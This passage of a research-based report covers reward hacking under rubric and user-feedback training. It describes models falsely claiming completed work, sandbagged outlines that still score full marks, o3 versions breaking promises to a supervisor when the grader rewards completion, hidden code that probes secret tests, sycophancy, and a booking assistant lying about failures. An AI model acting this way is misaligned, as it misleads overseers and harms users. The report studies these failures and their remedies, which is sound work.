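- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them. For example, an answer might tell the parent to watch for a rash but not for trouble breathing, when the criterion required both.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The grader gave credit for something the answer only implied. "Call your doctor now" might earn the points for stating that fever is more dangerous in very young babies.
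- **Loose matches (29%).** The grader accepted a related point in place of the required one, such as general advice about thermometers instead of the temperature that counts as a fever.

The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Switching to a better grader seems to reduce all three without eliminating any.

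### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A model can also raise its score when the grader applies the rubric correctly, because the rubric may leave out things that matter. After the medical training with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

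| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to the rubrics, in which 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead someone. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while its results on the criteria for correctness and avoidance fell slightly.

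The preference for the untrained model may come partly from the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and to score a short, accurate answer above a longer list with several errors. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but people might have weighed completeness differently.

The choice of judge can matter too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) ran a similar comparison after training Qwen3-4B, another small model. In medicine, two judges from different companies preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide. In science the figures were 1% and 90%, so whether training appeared to greatly improve the answers or make them much worse depended on the judge. The evidence of a decline is therefore much stronger for medicine.

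### Easy points and essential advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also scored the medical answers in two ways. With training, the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which is the kind of score developers usually report, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to get emergency care, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

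One test message reads only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to get care not be buried in text. In another case, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before saying to call 911.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore drop the essential advice, add one medical term and still earn a higher reward.

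Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics leave out, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up the criteria one by one. The paper tested this by having the grader read the whole checklist, with the same criteria, and give a single overall mark. The score on the physicians' criteria ended at 36.7 instead of 26.0, recovering 38% of the loss. Halving the limit on answer length made answers 42% shorter but left the score at 27.1. The way the points are combined therefore matters, but most of the loss remains, so missing criteria could still be an important cause.

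The researchers propose a protocol-level rubric as a remedy. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of a task, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if the answer makes an error such as delaying urgent care.

In the fever example, one group of criteria might combine urgent care with warning signs, and another might combine temperature with fluids. C would keep its 0.6 and B would drop to 0.4, but A, the short answer with the right advice, would now get 0. B would still be above the answers' new average of 0.25, because the groups' points are still added together.

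In the medical experiment, training with protocol-level rubrics raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8. Training with the single overall mark gave almost the same score and took much less preparation. Both scores are well below the untrained model's 54.1.

The effect of rubric training varies with the kind of answer. With ordinary summed rubrics, scores for how well an answer suited the request fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. For an office assistant that mostly drafts documents, the writing result may be more relevant than the medical one.

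### Claiming to have done the work

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, describe a cruder way to fool a grader. They first trained a model on answers from a stronger one that could see the rubric, then continued with rubric-based reinforcement learning on science questions. The model increasingly claimed that its answers met the requirements, and after 600 steps, 75.2% of its answers contained such phrases.

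One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model provided no derivation but described it as complete, correctly labelled and at least 7,000 words long, and got full marks. Another model's answer, which gave actual formulas, got 0.648. When the researchers told the same grader to ignore such claims and quote evidence for each point, the average score for the first model's answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

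In another run, the model wrote outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions to "discuss the performance implications" and provide a final answer. The grader gave this response 30 out of 30 points.

The problem probably began with the stronger model's answers. The model was told to maximise the rubric score, so some of its answers may have mentioned how well they met the criteria, and reinforcement learning then rewarded such phrases. When Wang and colleagues instead had the stronger model guide the smaller one word by word as it wrote its own answers, only 1.7% of the later answers contained them. Regrading lowered the average score only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889.

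A stricter grader should also help, because most of the drop in the first model's score came from telling the grader not to reward claims. But the researchers used the stricter instructions only to check finished answers. A model trained against them might find another way to earn the points.

### Following the grader over the user

These models learned the weaknesses of particular graders and rubrics. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader of any task is likely to reward. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves just like one trying to help users, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

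Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created a conflict between what the grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leadership wanted. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in a training run that had not included safety training, then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.

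Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed to finish the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar result.

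The researchers wrote documents that gave graders and users opposite preferences in harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers. When users and developers conflicted, the model's choices changed much less. The trend toward the grader was clear on short programming problems but mixed on longer coding exercises, and the researchers don't know why.

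This was one training run, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The run studied reinforcement learning in general, so it can't show how much rubrics contribute. But it exposes a weakness in using new tasks to check for reward hacking. New tasks can catch a model that has learned the quirks of one rubric, but a model that is good at guessing what graders reward might do well on them too, then behave differently when it expects no grading.

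### How well do the remedies work?

A stronger grader had the clearest effect. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, using one meant that overall quality, as judged without the rubric, fell by about 1 point instead of 2.3 in medicine and by 0.3 instead of 1.7 in science. The main obstacle is the cost of running the grader, which has to mark many answers at every training step.

Developers can also leave out some criteria at random. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this at each training step, scoring all the answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria. If a step leaves out the fluids criterion in the fever example, B's reward falls to 0.5 and C's rises to 0.75. This is meant to keep the model from relying on any one criterion. For example, if a rubric always rewards good organisation, the model might learn to open every answer with a tidy summary.

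They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, check the answers every 20 steps. These are Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B on questions from outside the training set:

| Subject and method | Best score during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
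| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In both subjects, the model trained on the full rubric was better at its peak than the dropout model was later in training, so stopping training at the right time helps more than dropout. GPT-4o-mini's scores didn't show the decline, because they kept rising after Claude's had begun to fall.

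Some rubrics have several criteria that measure the same thing, which weakens dropout. If each of three overlapping criteria has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Dropping overlapping criteria as a group removes them all half the time, and it gave better results at every model size tested.

A developer can decide when to stop training by having a stronger grader check a sample of answers at intervals, which costs far less than using it throughout. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no outside grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

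Another approach is to repair the rubric before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In their system, RubricArmor, one AI model writes flawed answers that pass the current rubric, a second confirms that the flaw is serious, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

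The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also got the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the benefit varied a lot. On a test that adjusts for answer length, Qwen2.5-3B's win rate was 24.3% with the repaired rubrics and 18.2% with the simple ones, while the stronger Qwen3-4B's was 42.4% and 41.7%. The evidence that the repairs reduce exploitation is only indirect, because the researchers didn't track it during training. The method also can't fix flaws that the attacking model doesn't find.

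Developers can also keep some criteria out of training and use them only for checking, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did with the physicians' criteria. This reveals a decline but doesn't prevent it. The criteria used for checking become another target if a developer keeps using them to choose between versions of a model.

### From short answers to office files

The rubric experiments used models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The largest commercial models probably have many more. AI models wrote most of the training rubrics, and the answers were texts of a few pages at most. Leading developers have better graders and don't publish full details of their training, so the percentages here are poor estimates of what happens to a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

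The underlying problem is more likely to carry over. With the weak medical grader, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Larger models produced better answers by the panel's standards, but a similar share of their new credit was false. The most advanced models also show signs of grader-focused behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests.

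Some tricks are harder when a model has to produce files. A program can check whether a promised spreadsheet exists and whether its formulas run, so a model would gain less by merely claiming to have made one. But long rubrics offer many easy points. A financial spreadsheet could have all the right tabs, charts and headings but be based on a wrong growth rate, and that error might fail only one criterion out of 150.

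Graders also have trouble inspecting complex files. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index passed at least 12% of GPT-5.5's failures, and in training each false pass would have rewarded failed work. Rubric training may still be worthwhile for office work. It improved writing, and a small Qwen model passed more GDPval tasks after Snorkel AI trained it on similar ones. To find out whether the work itself has improved, a developer could show experts deliverables from before and after training, without the rubric, and ask which they would rather use. In the rubric experiments described here, AI models rather than experts made those comparisons.

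## What happens when user approval becomes the target?

Instead of using a rubric, developers can train a model on its users' reactions. A thumbs-up is very easy to collect, and it comes from the person the assistant is supposed to help. But it only measures whether that person liked the answer, which doesn't show that the answer helped them.

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to put their savings into a friend's café. One answer praises the plan, and another warns that the rent would leave no profit. The user rates the answer within seconds, long before the café succeeds or fails. They would rather hear a yes, and they probably can't check the rent calculation, which is why they asked for help.

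*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, uses "sycophancy" to mean unjustified agreement or endorsement. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic AI's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic AI's. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more, although it could harm their judgment.

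### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy, but OpenAI didn't estimate by how much.

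The update then generally scored well on OpenAI's own test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

OpenAI's A/B tests evaluate models in real use, based on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The ratings were a poor check on this update because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. The sycophancy that training had rewarded would also have raised the model's ratings in the tests.

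The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI then committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early.

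### Hearts and goodbyes

OpenAI didn't publish the size of these effects, but Meta did for a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, which scores answers during training, to predict whether a Meta AI chatbot user would react to a reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed and varying the weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

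| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about 0.1% of replies originally got a heart, so the 28% increase is about 280 more hearts per million replies. About 21,000 more replies per million contained "bye".

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and to people who hadn't finished talking. It also became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

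The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on paid annotators' preferences, so it also measures approval. The 16% drop shows that the annotators' and users' preferences conflicted, but it doesn't measure how much worse off users were. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. That is evidence that people who like the chatbot come back to it, but people might also come back to a chatbot that flatters them.

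### Publishing the best of several scores

Arena scores models on user approval by having visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit that drew on 2 million of these comparisons, found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 in early 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

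As with GDPval scores, picking the best result inflates a rating even if the versions are identical. If three copies of a model with a true rating of 1200 score 1191, 1203 and 1214, and the developer publishes only the highest score, the published rating is 14 points too high.

With n identical copies, the average inflation is

c_n × s

where s is the standard error of one rating and c_n is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes, which gives an s of about 11 points for a model that wins half its comparisons. Since c_n is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and about 2 for 27, the inflation is about 6, 17 and 22 points.

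The auditors submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena, which scored them 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. But a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

Arena puts the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the formula's result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains from simulations, but its figures conflict. One passage gives about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. Such figures depend on how much the researchers assume the versions differ, as Arena objected.

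Arena also argued that the inflation disappears as new votes come in, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Suppose the true ratings of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and s is 11. The top scorer would be about 35 points above the average version. About 8 of those points would be luck, which new votes would remove. The other 27 would remain, because that version is better at winning votes. Whether it is also more helpful depends on why people vote for it.

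Developers can also learn from Arena's data what visitors like. The audit estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. To test the data's effect, the researchers trained a small model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

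The paper treats this as a sign of overfitting, but training on chat requests wouldn't be expected to teach a model more exam facts. Requests from another source, such as WildChat, would have been a better test of overfitting. Arena also objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

### Llama 4 on Arena

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. Meta released a different, standard version for download. The experimental version ranked second and the standard one 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

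Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental model, in which it wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When Arena corrected for length and formatting, the model fell only to fifth place, so those features probably explain just part of its advantage over the standard version. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have stated more clearly that it had customised the model for human preference.

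Meta denied training on test sets. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Arena has since tightened its rules. A developer that offers a model early through the site must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model to the public, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If a developer has tested a model privately, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release.

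These rules address the model swap and the lucky scores. But developers can still test several versions and see the results privately, and the versions they drop leave the site without a public score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended that Arena publish every score and limit private tests to, for example, three at a time. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address the incentive private testing gives companies to game the system.

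### Manipulating a few users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model might learn if some users rewarded harmful answers. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models.

In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described temptations such as drug use, and some gave good ratings to answers that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise these users from background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

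Average scores can easily miss this. If a model gives harmful advice to 2% of users, 98% of its conversations look fine. This training didn't change the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The remedies sometimes backfired. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Adding safety examples made models look safer on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice about temptations, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

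The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment can't show how common such people are or how real ones would rate the answers. Meta later experimented with real users and found goodbyes and a change of tone, not this kind of manipulation. But hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users may be especially vulnerable.

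### Learning from what users write next

User reactions can also teach a model to avoid mistakes. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on follow-up messages in WildChat. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

An AI model sorted the messages into five levels of satisfaction, and the researchers dropped the neutral ones. That left 186,000 examples on a scale from 1, for an explicit rejection, to 4, for explicit satisfaction. If y is the user's level, the reward is

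R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

For example, if these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6.

Users also complain when an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request, so the researchers had an AI model find and correct the labels that counted these refusals as failures. The AI model changed only 572 labels, but the smaller of the researchers' two reward models then preferred a justified refusal in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. The correction also made that reward model too cautious. When a request was harmless, it preferred the helpful answer 72% of the time, down from 97%.

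The larger reward model scored 69.7% on a test of whether it could pick the better answer despite misleading differences in style, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On another common test it scored 86.0%, below the leader's 95.1%. Training Llama 3.1 8B with this reward model raised Llama's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6.

Peng and colleagues suggest that users tend to complain about long, wrong answers, which would explain the good result on misleading style. But users can only complain about mistakes they notice. The person with the café plan might thank the assistant for bad advice, which WildReward would count as a success. WildReward also counts a relevant follow-up question as a good sign, although *MonitrLLM* found that users reported failure more often in conversations with follow-ups.

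### Judging the outcome

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help when users discover a mistake later, but people can remain satisfied with an assistant that isn't good for them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people talked to either a sycophantic or a neutral AI over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic one consistently felt better understood by it and turned to it more for advice. They also became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group, although the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much time they spent with others. If users had been surveyed only about the assistant, they could have rated the sycophantic one higher even after three weeks.

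*RLHS* (2025) instead shows people a simulation of what happens after the user follows the advice, before they rate it. Someone who sees the café run out of money would probably give the encouraging answer a lower rating. In simulations of three advice tasks and experiments with people, training on these later ratings benefited users more than training on immediate ones, and satisfaction stayed high. But if the simulation wrongly predicts that the café will thrive, the training rewards the wrong advice. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

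*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) proposes judging assistants by their long-term effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions, and sense of agency and identity. The paper does not measure these effects itself. To test the effect on thinking, a developer could randomly assign students to one of two assistants for a month of algebra homework, then test them without any help. If one assistant simply did the homework, students might well give it more thumbs-ups.
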